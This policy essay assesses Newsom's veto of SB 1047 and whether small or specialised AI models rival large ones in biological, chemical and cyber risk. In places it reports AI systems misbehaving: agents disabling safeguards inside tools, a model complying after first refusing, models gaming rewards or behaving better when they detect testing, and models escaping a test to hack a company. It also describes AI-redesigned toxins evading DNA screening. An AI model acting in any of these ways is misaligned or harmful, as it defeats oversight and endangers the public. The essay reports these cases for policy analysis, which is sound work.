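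Other research has tested one of the main barriers to turning a design into a physical weapon. Companies that make DNA to order often check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, summarises work by Microsoft researchers who used AI to write new versions of harmful proteins. The redesigned sequences kept the structures of the originals but looked harmless to the screening software. The discovery prompted upgrades to the software that now catch some AI-altered sequences. Lee and colleagues also note that, in some studies, biological tools have struggled to produce proteins that both evade detection and still work. The Microsoft experiments therefore exposed a weakness in screening but did not show that a person could get a working toxin past it.

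RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have made the most systematic attempt to rate AI-enabled biological tools. Their Global Risk Index, published in 2025, began with more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. The researchers sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of how pathogens behave, and selected 57 leading tools for closer study. They scored each for maturity, availability and abilities relevant to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 tools as red, the highest level of concern, and 15 as amber, meaning that each needed its own follow-up assessment. Several of the red tools could predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

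A red rating is a reason to examine a tool closely, not proof that anyone could cause mass casualties with it. Zakaria's first recommendation after monitoring is to test the priority tools in more depth. The 13 red tools out of 57 don't give a rate for the whole field, because the researchers picked the most advanced examples, but they do show that Newsom's worry applied to identifiable software. Most of the red tools are also easy to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that 61.5 per cent of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open source, which matches 8 of the 13.

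Specialised tools also have far fewer protections than general models. In Epoch AI's 2026 survey, 95 per cent of leading language models had some documented safeguard against biological misuse, compared with 1.4 per cent of the other biology models. Only 2.5 per cent of all the models surveyed had a documented risk assessment before release. Many of the unprotected models are probably harmless, and a safeguard on a tool that predicts enzyme activity would achieve little. But the developers of the few worrying tools mostly released them without the checks that SB 1047 would have required of a company with a large chatbot. This is the best evidence for the gap Newsom described.

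### Who could use a dangerous design?

Whether the gap matters as much as Newsom suggested depends on the user. GovAI's paper argues that some biological tools might make deadlier attacks possible without making attacks easier for unskilled people. The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, drafted with experts convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes the worst case. A sophisticated attacker uses biological tools to design a pathogen more dangerous than any in nature, then produces and releases it, causing damage on the scale of COVID-19 or much greater.

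Very few people could attempt this. An attacker has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write code to run it and judge which outputs are worth pursuing. Someone then has to make and test the designs, and Teran reports that the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical laboratory work remains a significant constraint. A team that can do all this already has most of what it needs to work with dangerous pathogens, so for many attackers the tool would add less than their own training does. It would add most for the few skilled people who want a weapon worse than the known ones, and the harm they could do is very large.

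General models raise a different concern, because they can explain, plan and correct mistakes in ordinary language. When Newsom wrote, there was little evidence that this help was dangerous either, so he was comparing two mostly hypothetical threats. In an experiment published in January 2024, RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

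General models have since become much more capable. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compared AI agents with PhD biologists. Leading models matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical steps but had mixed results on steps that required creativity. By April 2026, according to Teran, both Anthropic and OpenAI had judged that their newest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, though not the expert-level help needed for a novel catastrophic weapon. Studies of whether language models help novices with real laboratory work have had mixed results so far.

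People with bad intentions also appear to be trying general models. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure of five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases do not show that any of the users could have carried out such a plan. Anthropic could find them because they sent their requests to its service, whereas someone who runs a downloaded protein-design tool on a private computer leaves no comparable record. The lack of known cases with specialised tools is therefore weak evidence that nobody misuses them.

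### When a general agent runs the specialised tool

General models can now operate specialised software, so the distinction between an expert's tool and a novice's chatbot has begun to become less clear. An AI agent is a system that uses a general model to plan a task, run programs and act on the results. In the RAND study, Lee and colleagues tested seven such models. They first asked 61 questions about which biological tool suited a given job, each in multiple-choice and open form. Many of the models scored around 80 per cent when the question described only the tool's function, but all did worse when they had to find the right tool for a realistic design problem.

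The researchers then gave agents two practical exercises, one with EVEscape and one with ESM3. The agents could often run the software, but few did so correctly every time, and many failures came from mishandled data. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. Models with private weights often refused tasks involving viral proteins, or their developers' filters blocked the requests. The study was done entirely on computers and did not test whether the designed proteins would work, so its results show how well agents can use the tools, not how dangerous the resulting proteins would be.

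*DRYLAB-Bench*, a benchmark published in October 2026, measured how much biological design tools add to what language models can do. It scored the risk of the mutations that models proposed, first on their own and then after several rounds of work with the tools. The average score across all models rose by about a third, from 0.359 to 0.475. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash gained about 0.2 each. Models with low initial scores tended to gain more, which the benchmark's analysis attributes to a ceiling set by the tools. The benefit fell sharply when the available tools measured something other than the property the model was trying to improve. These computed scores don't directly measure what would happen in a laboratory, but they suggest that a general model makes a specialised tool easier to exploit, while the quality of the tool limits the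 result.

General models can also do some of the design work. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) put 631 toxin-design requests to 32 language models. It counted an answer as harmful only if the model complied, the protein was biologically plausible and software predicted that it would be toxic. Most models complied freely, and the highest harmful rate was 50.7 per cent. Skill at generating proteins explained the differences between models better than safety training did, and a model's refusal rate did not predict its harmful rate. Although the toxicity was again only predicted, the finding weakens the claim that small models do the design work while large ones only give advice.

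*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that AI agents may lower the skill needed to use biological tools and may also help experts build worse weapons. Agents may rebuild restricted tools from published papers, and experiments suggest that they can ignore or disable safeguards inside a tool. The Forum concludes that protections need to cover the general model as well as the tool. This conclusion is more credible because the Forum's members sell general models and so have some commercial reason to play down their products' role.

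This matters for Newsom's argument because, if a small tool and a large model are dangerous mainly in combination, a law that covers the large model also reduces some of the harm from the small one. In the earlier invented case, large models would cause 20 units of harm and small models 80, and the bill halves the harm from large models. Complacency had to raise the harm from small models by only 12.5 per cent to cancel the benefit. But if half the harm from small models, 40 units, could happen only when an agent built on a covered model operated the tool, the bill might halve that harm too. It would then prevent 30 units instead of 10, and complacency would have to raise the harm from small models by 37.5 per cent to cancel the benefit.

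SB 1047 fits this reasoning fairly well. It would have required developers to consider whether a model could materially enable a catastrophe, including by running protein-design software for a user with no training. But it would not have covered attacks by skilled biologists, who can run the tools without an agent. A less skilled person might also use an agent built on a general model below the bill's threshold, if such models are good enough.

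### How strong is the claim in each field?

In biology, "equally" dangerous is a reasonable forecast for well-equipped expert teams. Such a team could plausibly do more harm with a specialised design tool than with a chatbot, since the tool may offer designs the team could not have found alone. The phage genomes and the red-rated tools support this, although nobody has shown that a tool can produce a dangerous human pathogen. "More dangerous" is harder to defend in general. General models reach far more people, have improved quickly since 2024 and can increasingly operate the specialised tools, so a comparison has to weigh a worse possible weapon available to a few people against a larger number of potential attackers. No study has measured both.

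It has also become less safe to assume that specialised models are small. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery that Teran describes as the company's first frontier model built for a particular field. It connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and it outperformed the general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a biology benchmark. A specialised model like this could be both highly capable and expensive to train, in which case a compute threshold might cover it.

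The claim is weaker for chemistry. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, reported an experiment with software that normally avoided designing toxic molecules. When they made it favour toxicity instead, it generated 40,000 candidate molecules in less than six hours. These included the nerve agent VX and many new compounds that the software predicted would be more toxic than known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of them. The experiment needed far less compute than a large language model, so it is probably the clearest example of Newsom's point from before the veto.

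But a list of toxic molecules does little to make a chemical attack easier. Governments have known about VX for decades, and the hard parts are obtaining the ingredients, making the agent in quantity without being poisoned, and spreading it. A chemical does not reproduce or pass from person to person as a virus does, so even a more toxic one harms only the people it reaches. The main new danger is a compound that does not appear on any list of controlled chemicals. For most attackers, practical help with a known agent would be more useful than a new formula, and general models are more likely to provide that help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that leading language models had extensive knowledge of chemical weapons and that most refused fewer than 10 per cent of harmful chemistry requests.

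The other main danger SB 1047 named was cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and here the evidence suggests that general models are the greater threat. Teran reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a general model Anthropic announced in April 2026, found previously unknown flaws in real software, and that Anthropic withheld it from general release. No small model built only for hacking is publicly known to have done anything comparable. If small models become a serious cyber threat, they are more likely to be general models than specialised ones, reaching the same ability as larger models with less compute.

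## How capable are general models trained below 10^26 operations?

A general model can also be very capable with little training compute. Developers achieve this by improving their training methods, training a model on a stronger model's answers, or giving an ordinary model extensive practice on scored tasks. These methods weaken the link between compute and ability that SB 1047 relied on. When Newsom vetoed the bill, the most advanced models had used about a tenth of its compute threshold, by the Assembly staff's estimate, so nobody could yet compare models above and below it. By December 2026 there was much more evidence.

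### How developers get more ability from fewer operations

Developers can reach the same level of ability with fewer operations as training methods improve, for example through cleaner data, more efficient network designs and better ways of adjusting a model's weights. These methods also spread, so they eventually help small developers as well as large ones.

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student's training looks cheap because its budget leaves out the cost of training the teacher. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which is known for its $6 million training budget. They write that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger model, R1, and that the $6 million left out R1's training. SB 1047's rules on derivatives would not have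 applied to a student model, because they covered copies of a covered model, and a student is a new model.

Reinforcement learning adds ability after the main training is over. In the main stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. Developers call its average prediction error the pretraining loss, and a lower loss is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as coding jobs, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets some of them beside scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

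| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the index. For scale, Epoch AI puts the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at about 8 points on its public version. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but still scored well below o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size.

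Reinforcement learning also uses compute, sometimes a great deal, so whether it lets a capable model stay under a threshold depends on whether the law adds that compute to the pretraining total.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available estimate of the gain from better methods. Benchmarks often become too easy for leading models within a year or two, so no single test can track progress for long. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50 per cent when the two are equal.

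They then related a model's ability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much ability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Each family used a single training recipe, so differences in ability came mainly from differences in compute. The calculated value of b for leading models rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

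Earlier estimates were lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put the gain at about threefold a year.

Suppose that some ability required exactly 10^26 operations in September 2024. With a sixfold gain each year, it would need 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8×10^24, two years later. The time in which the requirement falls tenfold is ln 10 ÷ ln 6 years, or about 15 months. A legislature that set a 10^26 threshold to catch that ability would find, 15 months on, that new models could have it with a tenth of the compute. Other rates give very different results:

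| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in September 2026 | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (earlier estimates) | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 2.8×10^24 | 15 months |
| 9-fold (models with the most efficient methods) | 1.2×10^24 | 13 months |
| 50-fold (top of the range) | 4×10^22 | 7 months |

The cost falls even faster, because chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, that cuts the cost of a given ability almost eightfold a year. Starting from Jack Clark's 2024 prices, an ability that took 10^26 operations would cost between $1.2 million and $1.8 million two years later. SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have risen with inflation over the same period.

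These figures depend on several assumptions, starting with the rate itself, which Ho and colleagues put anywhere from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. At 1-fold, a fixed threshold would not become outdated. Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The two older Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. The researchers could not explain the difference and trust the Llama 3.1 figure less.

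The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale of training. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they lacked the data to test it. They also excluded distilled models, so a developer with access to a strong teacher might progress faster. A developer without the leading companies' methods would progress more slowly, since the estimate describes models at the frontier.

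The past rate does not have to continue, either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That suggests the sixfold figure may be out of date, although 机器之心 reports that the capability index did not speed up as much. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the apparent acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of data.

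Finally, the calculation reduces ability to a single number. A model that matches an older one on average may be better or worse at a particular dangerous skill. The estimate is therefore good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly, but much weaker evidence about when models trained below it will have any given dangerous skill.

SB 1047's similar-performance clause, which Wiener's June amendments removed, would have lowered the compute needed to trigger the law as methods improved.

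### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same in a post on X and added that people tended to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

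That phrase matters more than the word "most" because it suggests that a model could be among the best in the world and still fall below a 10^26 threshold. Anthropic also releases small, cheap models, which would be expected to fall below it.

Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it put no limits on its own research. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A company that can train a leading model with little compute may have used far more to learn how to do it. A small rival could not get the same result just by buying the same number of operations.

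Neither man said which models were below 10^26 operations or published a total for any of them. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statements were consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26 operations. He guessed that the models below that threshold included several versions of Claude Opus, the next size down. He had earlier guessed about 3×10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, and his need to revise that figure after the disclosure shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which models a compute threshold covers.

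If Nesov is right, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. British government testers ranked it among the most capable models of its time at cyberattacks, so the threshold would have excluded a leading model in one of the fields SB 1047 named.

### What counts towards the total?

Anthropic did not publish its counting method. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. That still leaves open whether the company counted abandoned runs, the compute used to generate training data, or the training of any teacher model. Nesov suspects, for example, that one version of Opus learned partly from the larger Mythos.

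These choices can move the same model across the line. Take an invented project in which a company trains a teacher with 1.2×10^26 operations and then uses it to help train a smaller student:

| Compute counted | Running total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the student | 2×10^25 |
| Plus its reinforcement learning | 5×10^25 |
| Plus abandoned versions of the student | 7×10^25 |
| Plus generating training data | 8×10^25 |
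| Plus training the teacher | 2×10^26 |

Only the last row puts the student above 10^26 operations. Casper and colleagues would count every row, because a narrower rule lets a company hide most of a project's compute by distilling its own larger model. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, for leaving out the teacher's compute. Draft guidelines from the European Commission included it.

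Casper and colleagues would not count the operations behind free, openly available resources, since anyone can use them and their records are often unreliable. If the teacher were another company's open-weight model, they would leave out its 1.2×10^26 operations, and the student's total would stay at 8×10^25. This is practical, but it means a complete count can still be low for a capable model. They would also leave out operations done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of that work.

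They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Paying people to write data costs more than generating it with a model but avoids the large amount of compute that generation takes, so a company can lower one measure by raising the other. SB 1047 applied only above both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the bill's duties by staying below either one.

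Even a single operation can represent different amounts of work, because AI chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit ones. Nesov writes that Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time, and that older chips perform about twice as many. Two companies could therefore use the same chips for the same number of hours and report very different totals. A law that counts operations without specifying the format treats them differently for reasons unrelated to risk.

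### How far behind are open and small models?

People who run an open-weight model on a private computer avoid the kind of monitoring that Anthropic can apply to Claude, and they can often remove the model's safeguards. The most useful comparisons are of cyberattack ability, where several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the most capable models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models, whose weights are private. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months before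 it. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

The open models were also cheaper to run. An attempt at the network attack cost roughly $85 with the closed models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests do not show that these models could break into a well-protected company. The institute also warned that open models might not repeat the large jump in ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

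Other measurements agree fairly well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of findings, puts GLM-5.3, a later version, six to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in October 2026. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 for each of the six releases it attacked.

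Open-weight models can take a lot of compute to train. AISI did not give training compute for the models it tested, so its results cannot show whether they were trained above or below 10^26 operations. Epoch AI has better evidence on the "smaller" models in Newsom's letter. It found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Models that run on home computers are almost certainly trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 30 billion weights might learn from 12 trillion tokens. That is 20 times as much data per weight as a 2022 study recommended, and typical of recent open-weight models, according to Epoch AI. Pretraining would then take about 2.2×10^24 operations, or 2 per cent of the threshold, before any reinforcement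 learning. Epoch AI's comparison of these models with the leading ones measured general ability, not skill at causing harm. If hacking ability spreads at the same rate, models on home computers will have the hacking ability by early 2027 that only the leading models had in early 2026.

### Does this support Newsom's objection?

The evidence supports part of Newsom's objection. Low training compute does not mean low risk, and a law with SB 1047's threshold would have missed some of the leading models of 2026. Newsom offered no evidence for this, though estimates of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency were already available in 2024. At that rate, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute would match one trained at the threshold about two years earlier.

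The evidence fits Newsom's wording less well. Claude is a general model, and Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers. Its models are "smaller" only in that they were trained with fewer operations. A legislature could cover them by lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic has urged since June 2026, or by placing duties on the company instead of the model. Neither change would require an academic laboratory to hire auditors, so this gap is much easier to close than the one for biological tools.

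Newsom also wrote that smaller models might prove more dangerous than large ones, and Kaplan's post contains some support for that. As 机器之心 reports, Anthropic ran automated checks for misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developer's intentions, on four models that had gone through the later stages of training together. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had the worst score, 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had the best, 2.67. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards smaller models with very heavy reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He called the evidence preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. A less capable model can also do less damage when it misbehaves.

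The disclosures strengthen the false-security argument, at least in theory. In the earlier invented example, large models caused 60 units of harm and small ones 40, so complacency had to raise the harm from small models by 75 per cent to cancel the bill's benefit. If half the harm attributed to large models comes from leading models trained below 10^26 operations, the bill would prevent 15 units instead of 30. The models outside it would cause 70 units, so a rise of about 21 per cent in their harm would cancel the benefit.

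That assumes a company would treat its models above and below the line differently. A developer with one safety team and one set of tests might well use them on every leading model it releases, even though SB 1047 would not have required that, and the bill would then prevent the full 30 units.

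## How did the bill's supporters and critics answer the small-models argument?

Critics of compute thresholds had argued since the spring of 2024, before Newsom did, that a threshold would miss dangerous small models. Most of the bill's opponents in industry worried instead that it covered too much. After the veto, supporters mostly argued that a gap in the bill was no reason to reject it, and said much less about whether small models were dangerous.

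### Warnings before the veto

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the case most fully in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, an essay that the AI company Cohere put on its research site in July 2024. Hooker (2024) called existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She mentioned California's bill but mainly criticized President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act.

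Hooker's evidence was that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion weights scored below the best model under that size. Hooker credited cleaner data and better training methods. She also pointed to inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

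She doubted that anyone could choose the right threshold, because researchers were bad at predicting which abilities would appear at which scale. A threshold set too low would cover too many models, and one set too high would be "decorative". No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. No model in use had reached 10^26, so a threshold at that level addressed hypothetical future models and ignored the risks of current ones.

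Her comparisons are based on the number of weights, however, while the laws set thresholds in operations, and a small model can use many operations if it is trained on far more text. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion. At six operations per weight per token, Falcon used roughly 3.8×10^24 operations and Llama 7×10^23. Llama had 4 per cent of Falcon's weights but used almost a fifth of its compute. Llama was also the newer model, so the comparison shows that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but it does not show that the largest new models are no better than small ones.

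A study described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* found a 96.5 per cent correlation between dozens of models' scores for general ability and the logarithm of their training compute. The center is affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors. Her finding is still compatible with this one, because compute can predict ability well across models that differ a thousandfold in scale even when better methods reverse the order of two models that differ fivefold.

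Hooker proposed keeping thresholds but adjusting them each year to a fixed percentile of newly released models, and adding a risk index that combined several measures. Newsom treated a similar weakness in SB 1047's threshold as a reason to veto the bill. Hooker's essay also supports only the first half of his phrase "smaller, specialized", because it is about general models that improve with better training, not tools for biology or chemistry.

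In the spring of 2024, Dean Ball, who later supported the veto, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives AI developers another reason to use less compute, which they already want to do because it costs money. He contrasted this with banking, where larger banks have heavier legal duties but still want to grow. He cited an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many weights.

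Ball thought that any compute threshold led to one of two bad results. If the state kept raising it to match the frontier, the law would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones soon reached the same abilities with less compute. If the state left it at 10^26, the law would in time cover much of the industry. The $100 million condition that Wiener added in June pushed SB 1047 towards covering only the largest companies, which largely answered Ball's concern about burden but worsened the problem he saw with small models.

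Other opponents worried only about the burden the bill would impose. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that the tests for compute and cost regulated models instead of malicious uses. He also opposed making developers liable for what other people did with their models. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* predicted that the duties concerning modified copies would make large open-source models hard to develop or use in California. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom in its *CalChamber Statement on Governor's Veto of SB 1047* and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". None of the three asked for small models to be covered, so on this point Newsom's letter was closer to Hooker's essay than to his business allies' complaints.

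### What the bill's author and sponsors replied

Senator Wiener responded to the veto in a statement included in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release from the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. He said that Newsom had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", and called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He said he would have welcomed these points while there was still time to amend the bill. He added that the veto left the companies building the most powerful systems with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

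In their statements, the sponsors warned that catastrophic threats could arrive quickly and blamed the influence of the technology industry. Neither they nor Wiener discussed whether small models were dangerous. A bill can go too far in one respect and not far enough in another, so the contradiction Wiener pointed to does not refute Newsom. Wiener's complaint about timing is stronger, because Newsom objected too late for anyone to fix the problem. Wiener had spent the summer narrowing the bill at the request of people who thought it covered too much.

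Because there is no other binding rule, the fair comparison is between a law with a gap and no law, at least until a better one passes.

### Should California have passed the bill and extended it later?

Other supporters answered the small-models argument more directly. Zvi Mowshowitz responded to Newsom's letter line by line and collected other people's reactions. He quotes Michael Cohen as saying that the state could "start with rules on bigger models" and widen the law afterwards.

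Logically, this is a good reply, because legislatures amend laws constantly and a rule for large models doesn't prevent a second rule for small ones. Whether it is good politics depends on whether legislatures do widen such laws, and California's record since the veto gives some evidence.

Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, in 2025. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent checks, auditors inside AI companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. By 20 November the state had proposed measures including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, as Hashim,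 Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

So a partial law can attract additions, especially after an accident. But the four subjects in Newsom's order all concern what developers must do, not which models the law covers. Additions may also be slow. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that a California bill usually takes effect the following January, and that a faster one needs a two-thirds vote or some special route. Cohen therefore seems right that duties can be added later, but it is unproven that small models would be.

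### Does a filter need to measure danger?

Supporters of compute thresholds also argued that Newsom had treated a tool for selecting models to test as a measure of how dangerous they are. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to select models for testing. They call the debate over whether ability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", since a law can use both. Arnold and colleagues add that risk rises gradually, so no number separates safe models from dangerous ones, but that governments set such thresholds in every other field.

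A month after the veto, Transformer wrote that the compute threshold was meant to catch "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation might have. A state could set its threshold above the compute used for GPT-4 and below the amount expected for GPT-5, and require tests of every model above it. If GPT-5 and its rivals proved harmless, the state could raise the threshold. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users or a model's demonstrated impact, track ability less closely, and many are known only after release.

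This argument answers Newsom's suggestion that the bill judged models by their cost rather than their risk. It does not answer his claim about small models, because a model that the filter excludes is never tested. Transformer accepted that limitation to avoid thousands of pointless evaluations.

The state doesn't have to choose between a compute threshold and testing every model. The Global Risk Index identified the most worrying biological tools by what they do, without a compute threshold. RAND Europe and its partner assessed existing tools, whereas developers can estimate compute before training starts. But developers also know before training whether they will use viral sequences, so a law could use the subject of the training data as a second filter.

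By the time of the veto, the compute threshold was becoming a less reliable filter even for general models. Transformer conceded that OpenAI's o1, released that month, suggested that training compute might be losing its place as the main source of a model's abilities. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for answering questions, or bringing back a clause like the one in early drafts of SB 1047 that covered models with similar abilities, though it called this last option "a bit of a fudge".

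The gap on fine-tuning is harder to fix. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is under 10^24, or less than a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning. The bill would therefore have covered ordinary fine-tuning only through the original developer's duty of care, and not at all if the original model was not covered.

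A published threshold lets developers know in advance whether a law applies to them, an advantage its critics rarely mention. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework for vetting models before release. OpenAI was ready to release its new model, Sol, before the framework existed. According to Fortune (2026), it limited the first release at the government's request to customers the government had approved. OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. Officials with that much discretion could also delay a small specialised model if it worried them, which SB 1047 could not have done. But a small company has no way to predict when they will.

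### Do unknown dangers appear first in the largest models?

The case for a filter based on compute is that more capable models are likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones, as the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says. If capability follows compute, regulators should look first at the largest models.

Mowshowitz had relied on the same idea in June 2024 when he played down the $100 million condition, arguing that people would already know from a bigger model roughly what one of that size could do. On this view, the law gives the state an early warning. If developers' safety assessments revealed a new ability at 10^26 operations, and efficiency improved at the estimated sixfold a year, the state would have about 15 months before models trained with a tenth as many operations had the same ability.

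An early warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and the fixed $100 million condition would have stopped the state agency from extending coverage to cheaper models that were about to gain the dangerous ability. Transformer deliberately left open whether thresholds should rise over time to keep up with the most advanced models, or fall to cover dangerous abilities as they spread. The small-models argument raises that question, so Transformer's defence is incomplete by its own account.

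A compute threshold also works only if new dangers appear first in the largest models. In October 2024 Transformer could fairly say that the leading language models had always been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic has since disclosed that some of its models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so a new danger could now appear first in a model that SB 1047 would have exempted.

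The claim never worked well for specialised models. A protein-design tool isn't a smaller version of a chatbot, so a safety test of GPT-5 would not have shown whether the Evo models could help design a working phage. Hooker's doubts about predicting abilities from scale apply even more strongly here, since scale matters less in biology.

### Would a broader bill have had any chance?

Mowshowitz argued that a more comprehensive bill, with a lower threshold or none, "would have been more likely to be vetoed, not less likely". The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, defended the bill's narrow coverage because she saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping it easy for startups to enter the market.

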